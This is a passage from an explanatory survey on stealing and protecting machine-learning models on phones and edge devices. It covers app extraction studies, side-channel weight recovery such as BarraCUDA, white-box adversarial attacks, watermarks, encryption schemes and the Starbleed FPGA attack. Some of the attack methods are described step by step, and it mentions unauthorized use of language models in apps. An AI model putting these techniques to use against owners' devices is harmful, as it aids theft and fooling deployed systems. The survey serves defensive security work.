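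Ren and colleagues tested DeMistify on 1,511 leading Google Play apps with on-device models, selected in September 2021. It got meaningful results from 1,250 of them, or 82.73%. Custom formats offered no extra protection, since the tool worked on 88.43% of the 821 apps that used them. The sample is now five years old, so it is weak evidence of how well today's apps resist this attack.

The weights stay inside the app, so this isn't strictly model theft, and the attacker can't retrain the model or easily move it to other software. But they can use it without an account or a rate limit, and could run the app on a server to offer the bank's face recognition to other people. Unlimited answers also make query extraction easier.

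### Language models on phones and in browsers

There is less evidence about language models. *TZ-LLM* (2025), which proposes a way to protect them, warns that people can copy a language model off a phone after removing the phone maker's restrictions. It cites an earlier study, rather than a new count of language models, as evidence that apps leave models exposed.

*LM-Scout* (2025) examined 181 Android apps that use language models and found that 127 of them (70%) did not properly prevent outsiders from using those models. In many cases, its tool could automatically write a script that gave an attacker unrestricted access. Some of these models run on servers, so the finding is about unauthorized use (LLMjacking) and doesn't show that anyone could copy the weights.

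Still, nothing about a language model prevents the software methods from working, although the file is much larger. The models that Sun and colleagues extracted were no larger than about 20 MB, while one with eight billion weights at one byte each takes up 8 GB. A web page that runs a model in the visitor's browser has to send the weights to the visitor's computer first, and most people control their computers more completely than their phones. Companies that ship a private model have the most to lose. But a thief would gain nothing by extracting the phone version of a Gemma 4 model from an app, because Google lets anyone download it.

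### What can an attacker learn from the hardware?

If someone who holds the device learns nothing from its software, they can attack the hardware. Oesch and colleagues describe four approaches for an attacker with A3 access, each revealing different information.

Engineers use a debug port to pause a processor and inspect its memory. If the maker leaves the port working in the finished product, it may expose the decrypted weights directly. An attacker can also read the firmware, the built-in software, from the device's storage chip. This reveals the code that loads the model, how the device communicates with its owner's other devices and, if it isn't encrypted, the model file itself.

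Fault injection can get an attacker past a device's protections, though it usually reveals nothing by itself. For example, the attacker might cut the processor's power for a tiny fraction of a second, just as it checks whether the debug port should be locked. If the processor skips the check, the attacker can use the port. Measuring the device's power use or electromagnetic emissions can reveal information even when the processor runs correctly, because different calculations use slightly different amounts of power.

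An attacker may also be able to record the weights as they move between chips. Nayan and colleagues describe the Hermes Attack, which recorded the unencrypted traffic between a computer's main processor and its graphics processor and rebuilt entire networks with identical weights. This doesn't work on a device that has both processors on one chip. An A4 attacker could probe the wiring inside the chip, but might destroy the device.

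### Recovering the architecture is easier than recovering the weights

An attacker who takes measurements of a running model can work out its architecture much more easily than its weights. Each layer takes a certain time to run and leaves a characteristic pattern in the measurements, and there are at most a few hundred layers to identify. There are millions of weights, and each has only a tiny effect on the measurements.

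Sometimes the attacker needs no equipment. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report an experiment on the Mali G52, a graphics processor for phones, in which researchers recovered models' architectures using only the time each operation took. They were right every time when the software's optimisation settings were fixed, and 97.2% of the time even when the names of the operations were disguised.

Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, ran 15 well-known image networks on a Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for products such as cameras and robots. They could easily tell the networks apart by their electromagnetic emissions. This is simpler than working out an unfamiliar design, because the attacker only has to pick from a list. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) had already tried the harder task, using a graphics processor's magnetic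 emissions to reconstruct details of a network's layers.

A thief who has only the architecture still has to train the model, and the architecture is often public anyway. Stealing it is mainly useful as a first step towards getting the weights.

### How can a radio signal reveal a weight?

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, recovered actual weights from two of NVIDIA's Jetson computers. Their attack relies on the fact that a processor can't add up a long list of products at once. It multiplies the first input by the first weight, stores the result, adds the second product, stores that, and so on:

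s₁ = w₁x₁

s₂ = s₁ + w₂x₂

Each stored result depends on only one new weight. The strength of the emissions depends partly on how many ones a number contains in binary. The attacker knows the inputs, so they can guess a weight, calculate the results it would produce and compare the predicted signal with the measured one.

Suppose the first weight is either 2 or 3, and the attacker measures the device while it processes the inputs 1, 3 and 5. A weight of 2 would give the products 2, 6 and 10, which are 10, 110 and 1010 in binary and contain one, two and two 1s. A weight of 3 would give 3, 9 and 15, which are 11, 1001 and 1111 in binary and contain two, two and four 1s. If the third measurement is much stronger than the first two, the weight is probably 3. The attacker can then work out s₁ and move on to the second weight.

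In practice, thousands of other calculations happen at the same time and drown out the signal, so the attacker has to repeat the measurement millions of times. Horvath and colleagues removed each computer's heat sink, cooled the computer with a separate fan and placed a small magnetic probe between components near the chip. An oscilloscope recorded the signal ten billion times a second.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
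| --- | --- | --- |
| Format of the weights | 16-bit decimals | 8-bit whole numbers |
| Collecting the measurements | 10 days | 1 day |
| Aligning them in time | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Calculating each weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

On the Jetson Nano, 20 million measurements were enough to identify each weight tested, and some weights needed far fewer. For each weight, the attack had to pick the right value from about 35,000 possibilities.

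The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the architecture and had a second, identical device to practise on. They demonstrated the attack on the first two layers of a version of EfficientNet, a common image network, and recovered one kernel, a small grid of weights that the network slides across the picture. They did not copy the whole network, so there is no accuracy figure to compare with the original's.

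At six minutes per weight, one computer would need 2.7 hours to copy a typical first-layer kernel, which has 27 weights (three by three pixels in three colours). Copying the smallest standard EfficientNet, which has about 5.3 million weights, would take it about 60 years. A thousand computers could finish in about 22 days, since most of the work can run in parallel. That would be feasible for a rich attacker, but the estimate assumes that later layers leak as clearly as the first two. Mistakes would also add up, because the attacker needs the correct output of each layer to attack the next one.

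If the maker has encrypted the stored model, the decryption key may be a better target than the weights, because a key is typically 128 or 256 bits long and unlocks all of the weights at once. Oesch and colleagues note that the same kinds of measurement can recover keys.

Published attacks may also be hard to repeat on other products. Nayan and colleagues reproduced the results of DeepSniffer, which infers a model's architecture from memory activity, but the attack failed on the real models they had collected. They could not run DeepSteal, which recovers parts of the weights by causing memory errors, because it supports only four outdated types of hardware.

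### Where has the research effort gone?

Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 works, which appear to include ten earlier surveys. The other 61 are experimental papers from 2019 to 2025, 17 about attacks and 44 about defences.

| Threat | Attack papers | Defence papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial inputs | 6 | 0 |
| Theft of models and other intellectual property | 4 | 27 |
| Exposure of private data | 2 | 10 |
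| Physical attacks | 2 | 3 |
| Tampering | 2 | 3 |
| Overloading the device | 1 | 0 |

The defence column adds up to 43, so one paper is missing from the review's breakdown. Theft has almost seven defence papers for every attack paper. The app studies show that models can be poorly protected even when many defences have been published. Many of the defences work only with one kind of hardware or one machine-learning framework, and Nayan and colleagues found several of them difficult to install or impossible to reproduce.

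The reviewers' search terms also affect these numbers. Their search for defences included terms such as "trusted execution", "obfuscation" and "model protection", but not "adversarial training" or "robustness", which probably helps explain the zero for adversarial inputs. Searching for phrases such as "on-device inference" would also miss many papers on hardware. Nayan and colleagues list 14 attacks that use side channels or intercepted data, compared with the review's two physical attacks, although some of the 14 are older or were not designed for edge devices.

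The review calls physical attacks the most reliable kind, with success rates of 97.2% to 100%. Those figures come from the Mali experiment, which recovered only model architectures, so they don't show that an attacker who holds a device can usually get the model's weights.

### How much theft happens outside laboratories?

The app studies show how many models people could copy, but not how many they have copied. Sun and colleagues found the best hint of real misuse, which was 60 cases in which apps from different companies used the same licence for a commercial model. Twelve companies shared one of these licences. One provider, Face++, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that works offline, so companies had a good reason to use one without paying. But some of the companies may have had the same owner or hired the same contractor, and companies can share a licence without extracting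 the model's weights.

Nayan and colleagues point out that most tools for protecting models inside apps come from industry, and they take this as a sign that theft is a serious problem in practice. This is weak evidence, because companies also buy protection against problems they have never had.

Model owners would seldom notice a theft. Someone who copies a model on their own phone doesn't have to send the model's owner anything, and the original keeps working. With an offline licence, the provider doesn't know how many devices run its model. By contrast, Anthropic could accuse other companies of distillation because millions of requests had passed through its own servers. Some owners also aren't looking for theft. When Sun and colleagues warned 12 major companies that their models could leak, five replied, and one of them had not known this was possible.

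The thief can then encrypt the copy, retrain it or run it on a private server, where the owner can see nothing more than its answers. *THEMIS* (2025) suggests that app stores could watermark each developer's model, so that it gives unusual answers to certain secret inputs, and then try those inputs on suspicious apps. This could expose a stolen model even if the thief had encrypted it. It would not catch a thief who never publishes an app and only uses the copy to practise attacks.

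## What can a thief do with a copied model?

A thief with a copied model can use or sell it without paying, learn about its training data, find inputs that fool it, and use those inputs against other devices that run the same or a similar model. The owner can limit some of this damage after the theft but cannot get the copy back.

### Free use and clues about the training data

The easiest option for a thief is to use the copied model unchanged. *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes AppLock, an app with about a million downloads. It used a commercial model to tell a live face from a photo, without checking for a licence, so anyone could have copied the model and its software library into a rival app. A thief may also be able to train the copy further for another purpose, which usually costs much less than training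 a new model from scratch.

A copied model can also reveal information about the people in its training data. In membership inference, an attacker tests whether a particular record was part of that data. This can work because models tend to fit their training examples slightly better than new ones. Suppose a clinic's skin cancer model typically gives a confidence score of 99% for photos it was trained on and 85% for others. If it gives 99% for a neighbour's photo, the neighbour may have been a patient there. This is only a clue, because a new photo that is easy to classify can also get a high score. In model inversion, the attacker searches for an input that produces a chosen output, such as a picture that gets a high score for one person's name.

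Someone with only query access can try both attacks, but a thief with the weights can make unlimited attempts and inspect the model's intermediate values. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) mentions model inversion as a possible use of a copied phone model but does not test it. Its results, like those of Deng and colleagues, are about fooling models, so they don't show how much private data phone models leak.

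### Why do the weights make a model easier to fool?

Suppose a tiny model looks at three pixels, each a number from 0 to 1, and computes a score:

s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5x₃

The model answers "stop sign" if the score is above zero. For the pixels 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, the score is 0.3, so it answers "stop sign". An attacker wants to change that answer without changing any pixel by more than 0.1.

An attacker who knows the weights can work out which way to change each pixel. The score rises by 2 for each unit of the first pixel, falls by 3 for each unit of the second and rises by 0.5 for each unit of the third. These three slopes are the gradient. The attacker lowers the first and third pixels by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1, which brings the score down to −0.25. Raising all three pixels by 0.1 would instead give a score of 0.25, and the model would still answer "stop sign".

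An attacker without the weights can find the slopes by changing one pixel at a time and watching the score, which takes three extra queries here. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and a single step would take one extra query for each. Better query attacks change many pixels at random and need far fewer queries, but they get only a rough estimate of the gradient. They get even less information if the model returns an answer without a score.

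In a real network, the slopes change as the picture changes, so the attacker takes many small steps and recalculates the slopes at each one. A program that has the weights can calculate all 150,528 slopes by working backwards through the network once, which takes about as long as running the model a few times. An attack that uses the weights in this way is called a white-box attack. Zhou and colleagues used 400 steps for each picture.

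### White-box attacks on real phone apps

Deng and colleagues collected 62,583 Android apps between May 2020 and October 2021 and found 245 different models in them. They counted a model as defeated if an attack could fool it on at least 80% of the test pictures. Standard attack programs, used without changes, defeated only 16 models (6.53%). One reason is that a thief needs to know how the app prepares its input, such as whether it rescales the pixels. When the researchers worked this out from the apps' code and adapted their attacks, they defeated 116 models (47.35%).

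Making the misleading pictures took an average of 2.73 minutes per model in white-box attacks and 62.43 minutes in black-box attacks, about 23 times as long. The researchers defeated 103 of the 204 models they could load outside the app (about 50%) and 13 of the 41 they could only query (about 32%). The two groups contained different models, so access may not explain the whole gap in success rates.

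Many of the models were in Google's LiteRT format, then called TensorFlow Lite, which runs a model forwards but doesn't calculate gradients. Zhou and colleagues turned 226 of 244 such models (92.6%), from apps released in 2021 and 2022, back into ordinary models, while existing conversion tools had managed only 16. Two years earlier, Deng and colleagues had thought this impossible, because converting a model for phones often rounds the weights and so loses information.

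Their tool, REOM, doesn't recover the original weights. It turns each rounded one back into an ordinary decimal with a formula whose constants are in the model file:

weight = (stored number − zero point) × scale

With a zero point of 128 and a scale of 0.01, a stored value of 200 becomes 0.72. The tool also replaces operations that don't support gradients with equivalent ones that do. The attacker doesn't need the original weights, because the phone runs the rounded ones.

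Zhou and colleagues then attacked nine image models. They compared pictures altered using the converted copy with pictures altered using a substitute, a similar public model they had trained further for the same task. The table shows how often the altered pictures fooled the model on the phone. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels.

| What the model recognises | Copy, size 0.01 | Copy, size 0.1 | Copy, size 1.0 | Substitute, size 1.0 |
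| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday objects (ImageNet) | 89.03% | 96.14% | 99.65% | 10.23% |
| Plants | 72.31% | 80.40% | 99.92% | 41.40% |
| Insects | 41.82% | 53.77% | 96.27% | 23.89% |
| Skin cancer | 1.91% | 20.58% | 100% | 3.02% |
| Sign language | 0.60% | 31.05% | 100% | 12.42% |

The paper's headline result, a rise in the attack's success rate from 10.23% to 89.03% with changes a hundred times smaller, is for the ImageNet model alone. With the smallest changes, the attack almost never fooled the skin cancer and sign language models. At size 1.0, having the copy gave a clear advantage on all nine models. The attack worked at least 96% of the time with the copy and at most 41% with the substitute. Making a model give one particular wrong answer is harder. At the same size, this worked on 72% to almost 100% of pictures with the copy, depending on the model, and on at most 11% with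 the substitute.

Both studies tested small image models from apps that are now four to six years old, so their percentages don't describe today's apps. But a thief who has the weights can still calculate the gradient, which is the reason for the advantage.

### Do the attacks work on other devices?

An attack prepared on a copied model should work on every device that runs the same model, even in a different product. Deng and colleagues found the same filter for sexual images in 19 apps, so a thief could use a single copy to prepare attacks on all 19.

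The researchers also attacked Nexar, a dash-cam app with about a million downloads that recognised traffic lights. They could only query its model, so they used 50,000 queries to train a substitute. Eight of the ten pictures they made with the substitute fooled Nexar's model. They warned that someone could put such a picture on the back of a car to mislead the driver behind, but did not report testing this on a road.

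One response is to give each device a slightly different model, as Zhang and colleagues do with VeilNN. It adds groups of artificial neurons whose effects cancel out, and splits or merges layers so that each copy has a different structure. It also disturbs the weights to change the network's answers a little, because an adversarial image would still work if the answers stayed the same.

The same group's second defence, BMO, changes only the weights. *Mind Your Boundaries* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) treats each row of weights as an arrow with a length and a direction. For example, the row (3, 4) has length 5, and BMO might turn it into (3.5, 3.57), which has the same length but a slightly different direction. The aim is to move the boundary between "stop sign" and "speed limit" a little on each device while keeping ordinary pictures on the correct side.

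| | VeilNN | BMO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks stopped, on average | 49.19% | 68.68% |
| Attacks stopped if the thief has the original model | 19.97% | At most 45.99% |
| Average loss of accuracy | 3.29% | 1.08% |
| What counts as a successful attack | Any wrong answer | One chosen wrong answer |

The table can't show which defence is better because of the difference in its last row. Getting a model to give one chosen wrong answer is harder than getting any wrong answer, so the BMO test was easier for the defender. The best earlier defence in that test stopped 22.32% of attacks. Both papers tested small image models, and BMO worked least well on the vision transformer, the most modern design among them.

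Even at 68.68%, a lot of danger remains. If a company has 1,000 cameras, one misleading picture would fool about 313 of them. An attacker can also prepare several pictures to fool one particular camera. If each had an independent 31.32% chance of working, at least one of three would work 68% of the time. In practice the chances are probably not independent, so extra pictures may help less.

An attacker with several copies may be able to reconstruct the original model by averaging their weights. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the original and each device's version is typically off by 0.10 in a random direction. The average of 25 copies would typically be off by only 0.02. Averaging should work fairly well against BMO, because all its copies have the same structure. It is harder against VeilNN, because the attacker must first work out which weights correspond. For a phone app, getting 25 copies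 might take only 25 downloads. Oesch and colleagues therefore want researchers to report how well such defences work for each number of captured devices. They also point out that the maker has to test and update every version.

### What can the owner do after a theft?

Running different models on different cameras doesn't help if every camera uses the same password. A thief who finds that password in one camera could log in to the company's server as any other camera, without fooling a model. Oesch and colleagues recommend that each device have its own credentials and only the permissions it needs, and that no device be able to sign updates for the rest.

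The owner can also check whether someone has changed the model on a device by sending it canary inputs, which are test inputs with known correct answers, and investigating if it gets any wrong. If an altered model makes mistakes on 5% of ordinary pictures, 100 random canaries have a 99.4% chance of revealing at least one mistake. But they won't reveal a backdoor unless one of them contains its trigger. A compromised device may also recognise the canaries and answer them correctly, and a thief with a copy of the original model can run it to get the correct answers. Canaries can't detect copying, because the original model keeps working normally.

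Once the owner knows which device a thief has captured, they can revoke its credentials. The server then stops sending that device updates, new keys or data. Revocation doesn't affect the weights the thief has already copied, which will work on any suitable computer.

To recover, the owner has to issue new credentials and perhaps a new model to the other devices. Devices that are rarely online will keep running the old model for a while. The owner should make adversarial images with the old model and test whether they still fool the new one. The owner also has to decide what a device may do while it is cut off. The owner can let a doorbell camera stop working, but shutting down a heart monitor because of a false alarm could do more harm than the theft.

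### How can an owner prove that a model is stolen?

An ownership watermark is a hidden mark that the owner puts in a model. Some watermarks are patterns in the weights, which the owner can check only with access to the suspect's model file. Others, like the one *THEMIS* uses, are unusual responses to secret inputs, which the owner can check by querying the suspect's product. This second kind works the same way as a backdoor. For example, a model that classifies clothing might answer "boot" whenever a picture of a dress has a certain small pattern in the corner. An independently built model would be very unlikely to do this consistently.

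The *THEMIS* tool extracts the model from a finished app, converts it into an editable form, and feeds it pictures with the secret pattern. For each picture, it swaps the model's score for the correct answer with its score for the chosen wrong answer. It then calculates new weights for the last layer that would produce the swapped scores, and rebuilds the app.

The tool marked the models in 327 of 403 Google Play apps (81.14%). It failed on the others because they resisted rebuilding or it couldn't extract an encrypted model. An app counted as a success if it still ran and responded to the secret inputs, so this figure doesn't show how many models became less accurate. In laboratory tests of the tool's best marking method, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point with plenty of suitable data, but by 3.5 to 12.8 points with none. No suitable data was available for the skin cancer app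 in the study, and a loss of that size could matter a great deal to its users.

*THEMIS* tested its watermark against three query extraction attacks. With the best marking method, models trained on the marked model's answers still gave the secret response at least 82% of the time, well above the 40% that the paper requires as proof of ownership. The paper did not test fine-tuning or pruning (removing less important weights), arguing that phone models are read-only and cannot be trained. This is a weak reason, because REOM had already turned such models into a form that supports training, and *THEMIS* itself makes them editable. The paper also says that only authorised app stores should have the tool, so that thieves cannot use it to remove marks, but the tool's code is public.

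A watermark is useful in a dispute because the owner can show a court or an app store that they can predict the suspect product's strange answers. But it doesn't stop a thief from using the model privately, because the owner has to query a suspect product to check for the watermark.

An ordinary watermark can't show which customer leaked the model either, since every copy has the same mark. The maker needs a fingerprint, a different mark for each device. A maker that already gives each device different weights could compare a leaked file with its records. But if the thief runs the model on a server, the maker can't see the file, so the fingerprint has to be detectable in the model's answers.

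Thieves can weaken fingerprints by combining copies. *BlackCATT* (2026) studied this in federated learning, where several participants train a shared model and each receives a copy. Simple fingerprints did not reliably identify the leakers after participants averaged their copies. Fingerprints designed to withstand averaging worked much better, and mostly still worked when participants mixed layers from different copies instead.

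Fingerprints can also point to innocent people. If a test wrongly matches one device in 10,000, a maker with 100,000 cameras should expect about ten false matches. Even a correct match identifies only the device, which its owner may have sold or lost to a thief before anyone copied the model.

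## What does encrypting a model protect?

Encryption keeps a model's weights secret while they are stored or sent, but not while an ordinary processor runs the model. How well it works depends mostly on who can get the key.

Suppose a company sells a translation app that runs its own model on the user's phone. The company encrypts the model, a server sends it to the phone, and the phone stores it. When the user opens the app, the app decrypts the model into memory, loads it into the graphics processor and runs it. The table shows who can read the weights at each stage if the key stays secret until the phone needs it.

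| Stage | Are the weights readable? | By whom? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer encrypts the model | Yes, until encryption finishes | An intruder on the developer's machines |
| The server sends it | No | Nobody without the key |
| The phone stores it | No | Nobody without the key |
| The app decrypts it | Yes | A2, or A3 through a working debug port |
| The app loads it | Yes | A2, or A3 if the weights pass between separate chips |
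| The processor runs it | Yes | A2, and possibly A3 or A4 through measurements or probing |

An A1 attacker can't read the weights at any stage, but can still try query extraction on the running model. Samsung's *Encrypt and execute model* warns that a graphics processor's memory can still contain model data after the app has finished with the model, so the weights may stay readable for a while.

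### Where is the key?

Nobody can realistically guess the key. AES, the standard encryption method, uses keys of at least 128 bits, which gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. A computer testing a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. Attackers therefore look for the key, or wait until the app has used it to decrypt the model.

The developer's simplest option is to write the decryption key into the app, which then works offline. But an attacker can unpack the app on an ordinary computer and search for the key, or follow the code that uses it. Scrambling the code only slows this down. Since every customer has the same key, the attacker only has to find it once.

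The company can instead keep the model's key on its server until the user logs in. *Protecting ML models running on edge devices and mobile apps*, a guide from the security company Cossack Labs, describes how this works. The phone creates a temporary key pair and sends the public key to the server with its login token. The server encrypts the model's key with that public key, so that only this phone can read it, and adds a download link that expires after about five minutes. The phone decrypts the model, then encrypts it again with a new random key for storage.

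An attacker can no longer find the key by unpacking the app, but can open an account and receive it as a customer. If they control their own phone's software (A2), they can copy the key or the decrypted model from memory. The company can refuse keys to suspicious accounts, such as those that keep switching devices. The app works offline after the first download if the phone keeps the key. To be able to withdraw access, the company has to make the app request the key each time, which prevents offline use.

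Some devices have secure hardware that stores a key and uses it without revealing it to the rest of the device. This works offline, and an A2 attacker can't copy the key to another device. But the attacker may be able to make the hardware decrypt the model, as the app does, or copy the decrypted weights from ordinary memory. An A3 attacker may be able to work out the key from the chip's power use or emissions.

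The strictest option is to release the key only after remote attestation, in which the device sends the server a signed report of what software it is running. Oesch and colleagues consider this the most useful function of a TEE on an edge device. An attacker who has modified the operating system should fail the check and get no key. To get it, they would have to exploit a flaw in the approved software after the check, or attack the hardware. The device needs a connection for the check but can work offline afterwards if it keeps the key, although the server then can't detect later changes to the device's software.

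Researchers have also tried locking a model to its device, so that the weights give correct answers only with a secret key in the hardware. Oesch and colleagues report that later researchers recovered information about the key in one such scheme, HPNN, from the locked weights and the model's answers, without reading the key from the device.

### How does Apple encrypt models?

Core ML is Apple's software for running models inside apps. In *Use model deployment and security with Core ML*, a talk for developers, Katti and Durant (2020) explain that Apple's server generates the encryption key, stores it and sends a copy to the developer. According to Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App*, the developer then adds one setting, and Xcode, Apple's programming tool, encrypts the model whenever it builds the app.

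Xcode encrypts the compiled model, a folder ending in .mlmodelc, which the phone runs. The first time the app loads the model, the phone's operating system fetches the key from Apple and stores it. After that, the app can load the model offline. Katti and Durant say that the stored model stays encrypted and that the decrypted version exists only in memory.

An attacker therefore can't get the key by unpacking the app. But the developer also has a copy of the key, which Katti and Durant suggest sharing with colleagues through a team's key store. Someone who breaks into that store can decrypt the model from any copy of the app without attacking a phone.

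*From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* (Pastuszak, 2026) found that Xcode encrypts models using AES with a 128-bit key. Pastuszak worked out how the encrypted files are arranged but couldn't get the key. FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system, delivers the key and decrypts the model, and Apple has made its code very hard to follow. One researcher's failure is only weak evidence that nobody can extract a key.

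Pastuszak used the model anyway, by attaching a debugger to the running app, finding where it calls Core ML for a prediction, and supplying other inputs. DeMistify does much the same with Android apps. Neither method gives an attacker the weights, and Pastuszak doesn't describe an attempt to copy them from memory.

Apple's system also makes apps depend on Apple's server. In July 2025, a developer reported in *ML models failed to decrypt and load* that an app already in use had suddenly stopped getting its key. Another team replied that all of its users had the same problem, which went away the next day. If phones fetched the key only once, only new installations should have failed, so some phones may fetch it again later.

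Developers who write their own encryption can avoid this dependence, but they may have to choose between fast predictions and keeping the decrypted weights off disk. In *MLModelAsset(specification:blobMapping:) with mlprogram model*, a developer describes decrypting a model and loading it entirely in memory. Its predictions were correct but much slower than usual. The fast method required writing the decrypted weights to a temporary folder, where an attacker could copy them.

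Apple now recommends a newer framework, Core AI, for generative models, though an Apple engineer confirmed in *Core ML RIP?* that the company still supports Core ML. The topic list in Apple's *Core AI* doesn't mention encrypting models. Apple may cover it elsewhere, but developers shouldn't assume that Core ML's encryption also works in Core AI.

### What can Android developers use?

Android developers can build a system like the one Cossack Labs describes. The guide recommends using Google's Play Integrity service to check that the app is genuine and that nobody has tampered with the phone before the app downloads a model. But it warns that a persistent attacker can alter an app to get past its own defences against debugging.

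Samsung documents a more complete system for its Knox devices. The developer encrypts the model with a 256-bit AES key and attaches a list of the apps allowed to use the model. Samsung's server sends the key needed to unlock such models only to a phone that passes attestation, and the phone keeps it in TrustZone, the TEE built into many Arm processors. The phone receives this key once, so it should be able to decrypt models offline afterwards. According to Samsung, developers can put the encrypted file on a public server.

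The program in TrustZone passes the model's own key to a system service outside TrustZone, which decrypts the model and sends it to the graphics processor or another accelerator. Samsung says this protects the weights from other companies' apps. An attacker who takes over the operating system after the check might still be able to read them. Apps on the approved list can also query the model, so a dishonest one could carry out query extraction.

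### How did Starbleed break encrypted chips?

Some edge devices run their models on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the designer can rearrange after it leaves the factory. A file called a bitstream describes the arrangement. Most FPGAs load this file from a separate memory chip, which someone who has the device can often read. Manufacturers therefore let designers encrypt the bitstream and store the key inside the FPGA, which decrypts the file each time it starts.

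In *The Unpatchable Silicon*, Ender, Moradi and Paar (2020) broke this protection on two families of FPGA from Xilinx, then one of the two largest manufacturers. Their attack, which became known as Starbleed, made the chip decrypt the bitstream for them, so they didn't need to find the key.

A bitstream contains commands as well as the circuit design, and the type of encryption that Xilinx used let an attacker alter a command without knowing the key. Ender and colleagues altered a command so that the chip copied a decrypted piece of the bitstream into a small storage area, called a register, that outsiders can read. The chip detected the alteration and restarted, but only after carrying out the command, and restarting didn't clear the register.

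Each attempt revealed only 32 bits, so the researchers automated the process and decrypted one chip's complete bitstream in three hours and 42 minutes. The attack worked fully on Xilinx's 7-Series and recovered 30 of every 32 bits on the older Virtex-6. It also let them create altered bitstreams that the chips accepted as genuine, so an attacker could change a device's behaviour as well as copy its design.

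Earlier attacks on these chips needed measuring equipment, but Starbleed needs only access to the connection used to load bitstreams. An A3 attacker has this access, and an A2 attacker may have it if another processor in the device loads the bitstream. Xilinx confirmed it couldn't fix the flaw without changing the silicon. Its newer UltraScale and UltraScale+ chips don't have the flaw, but FPGAs can stay in use for decades.

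Encrypting the bitstream may not protect the model even on a chip without this flaw. Oesch and colleagues point out that it doesn't cover weights that the FPGA loads separately from external memory. Encrypting only the bitstream hides how the circuits calculate but leaves those weights readable, so the designer also needs to encrypt them.

### Could a device run a model without decrypting it?

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. In a simplified example, a customer wants a server to add 5 and 3 without seeing them. The customer adds secret numbers, 70 and 40, and sends 75 and 43. The server returns their sum, 118, and the customer subtracts 110 to get 8. Real schemes are far more secure and also allow multiplication, so they can do most of a neural network's work. They approximate the remaining functions with additions and multiplications.

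The cost is falling but still very high. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, ran Meta's Llama-3-8B on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens. This took 366.4 seconds on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre graphics processor, and used 58.9 GiB of its memory. Two months later, You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, reported much shorter times:

| Model | One H100 | Eight H100s |
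| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B, 128 encrypted tokens | 94.5 seconds | 25.3 seconds |
| BERT-Base, a much smaller language model | 15.0 seconds | 4.94 seconds |

The Llama run is 3.7 times as fast on eight processors as on one, but it uses more than twice as much total processor time. The Llama times cover only processing the prompt, and generating each token of the answer would need more encrypted calculation. Without encryption, an H100 can process a prompt of this length in well under a second.

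These systems also protect the customer's prompt, not the model. The customer has the key, while the server keeps the weights unencrypted. Fan and colleagues state that their system doesn't protect the weights.

To hide the weights from a phone's owner, the company would have to encrypt them with its own key and have the phone calculate with the encrypted weights. The phone's answer would be encrypted too. If the phone had the key, an attacker could take it and decrypt the weights. If only the company had the key, the phone would have to send every answer to the company for decryption. The model would then no longer work offline, and the company could see the answers. Running the model on the company's server would be much simpler and cheaper.

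Homomorphic encryption suits a hospital that wants to use a cloud model without showing patients' records to the provider, if it can wait for the result. It rarely suits a camera or a car, which has to act on the model's output immediately.

### When is ordinary encryption worth having?

Ordinary encryption protects the model on a lost or discarded device if the key is in secure hardware. Someone who removes the storage chip then gets only encrypted data. If the key is on the same chip as the model, they get the key too. A company can also erase the key before throwing a device away, which makes every copy of the model encrypted with that key unreadable. But a finder who switches on a lost device may be able to use the model as its owner did. If the device has to fetch its key from a server each time it starts, the company can set the server to refuse the request.

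Encryption also protects **updates that someone intercepts**. An encrypted connection protects a model on its way to the device, and encrypting the file as well protects it on download servers and in backups. But TLS, the usual method for encrypting connections, is too demanding for the microcontrollers that run the smallest models, according to a survey cited by Tsiatsikas and colleagues. Cossack Labs suggests lighter methods, such as ASCON, for these devices. Starbleed also shows that encryption alone may not stop an attacker from altering a file, so a device should verify an update's signature before using any part of it.

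Third, encryption protects against **casual copying**. Between a third and a half of the models in the Android studies were readable without decryption, so anyone who unpacked those apps could take them. Encryption stops people who would do no more than unpack the app. It also makes models harder to collect automatically from thousands of apps, though it may not deter a competitor who wants one particular model.

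## Can trusted hardware hide weights while a model runs?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can hide a running model's weights from someone who controls the device's operating system, because the processor decrypts the weights in memory that the operating system can't read. It often can't hide them from someone who can open the device and take measurements.

### How does a TEE isolate a model?

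An Arm processor with TrustZone switches between an ordinary state, which runs Android or Linux and the user's apps, and a secure state, which runs a small separate operating system and a few trusted programs. *TZ-LLM* explains that a controller refuses any request for a protected memory address that comes from the ordinary state, even if Android or Linux made it. The controller also checks requests from graphics processors and other components that can read memory without involving the main processor.

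This stops an A2 attacker, who controls the ordinary software, as long as the secure side runs the right programs. Secure boot is meant to ensure that it does. When the device starts, code built into the chip checks the signature on the next program before running it, that program checks the one after it, and so on. The device should also reject old versions of these programs, because an attacker could install one with a known flaw.

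Remote attestation lets a server check which software a device started before the server releases a key to it. The server sends a new random number, and the device signs that number together with a hash of its software. The server then compares the hash with those of approved versions. The random number stops an attacker who has changed the device's software from reusing a signed report from before the change.

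Attestation covers only what the device measures. Oesch and colleagues warn that a report on the main processor gives the server no information about an attached accelerator.

### Why did designers protect only part of the model?

Most TEE software was designed for small jobs, such as checking a fingerprint. TrustZone can protect only eight contiguous regions of memory, which devices usually reserve at startup. Llama-3-8B with 8-bit weights needs about 8 GB, so reserving memory for it on a 16 GB phone would make half the memory unavailable to other apps, even when nobody was using the model.

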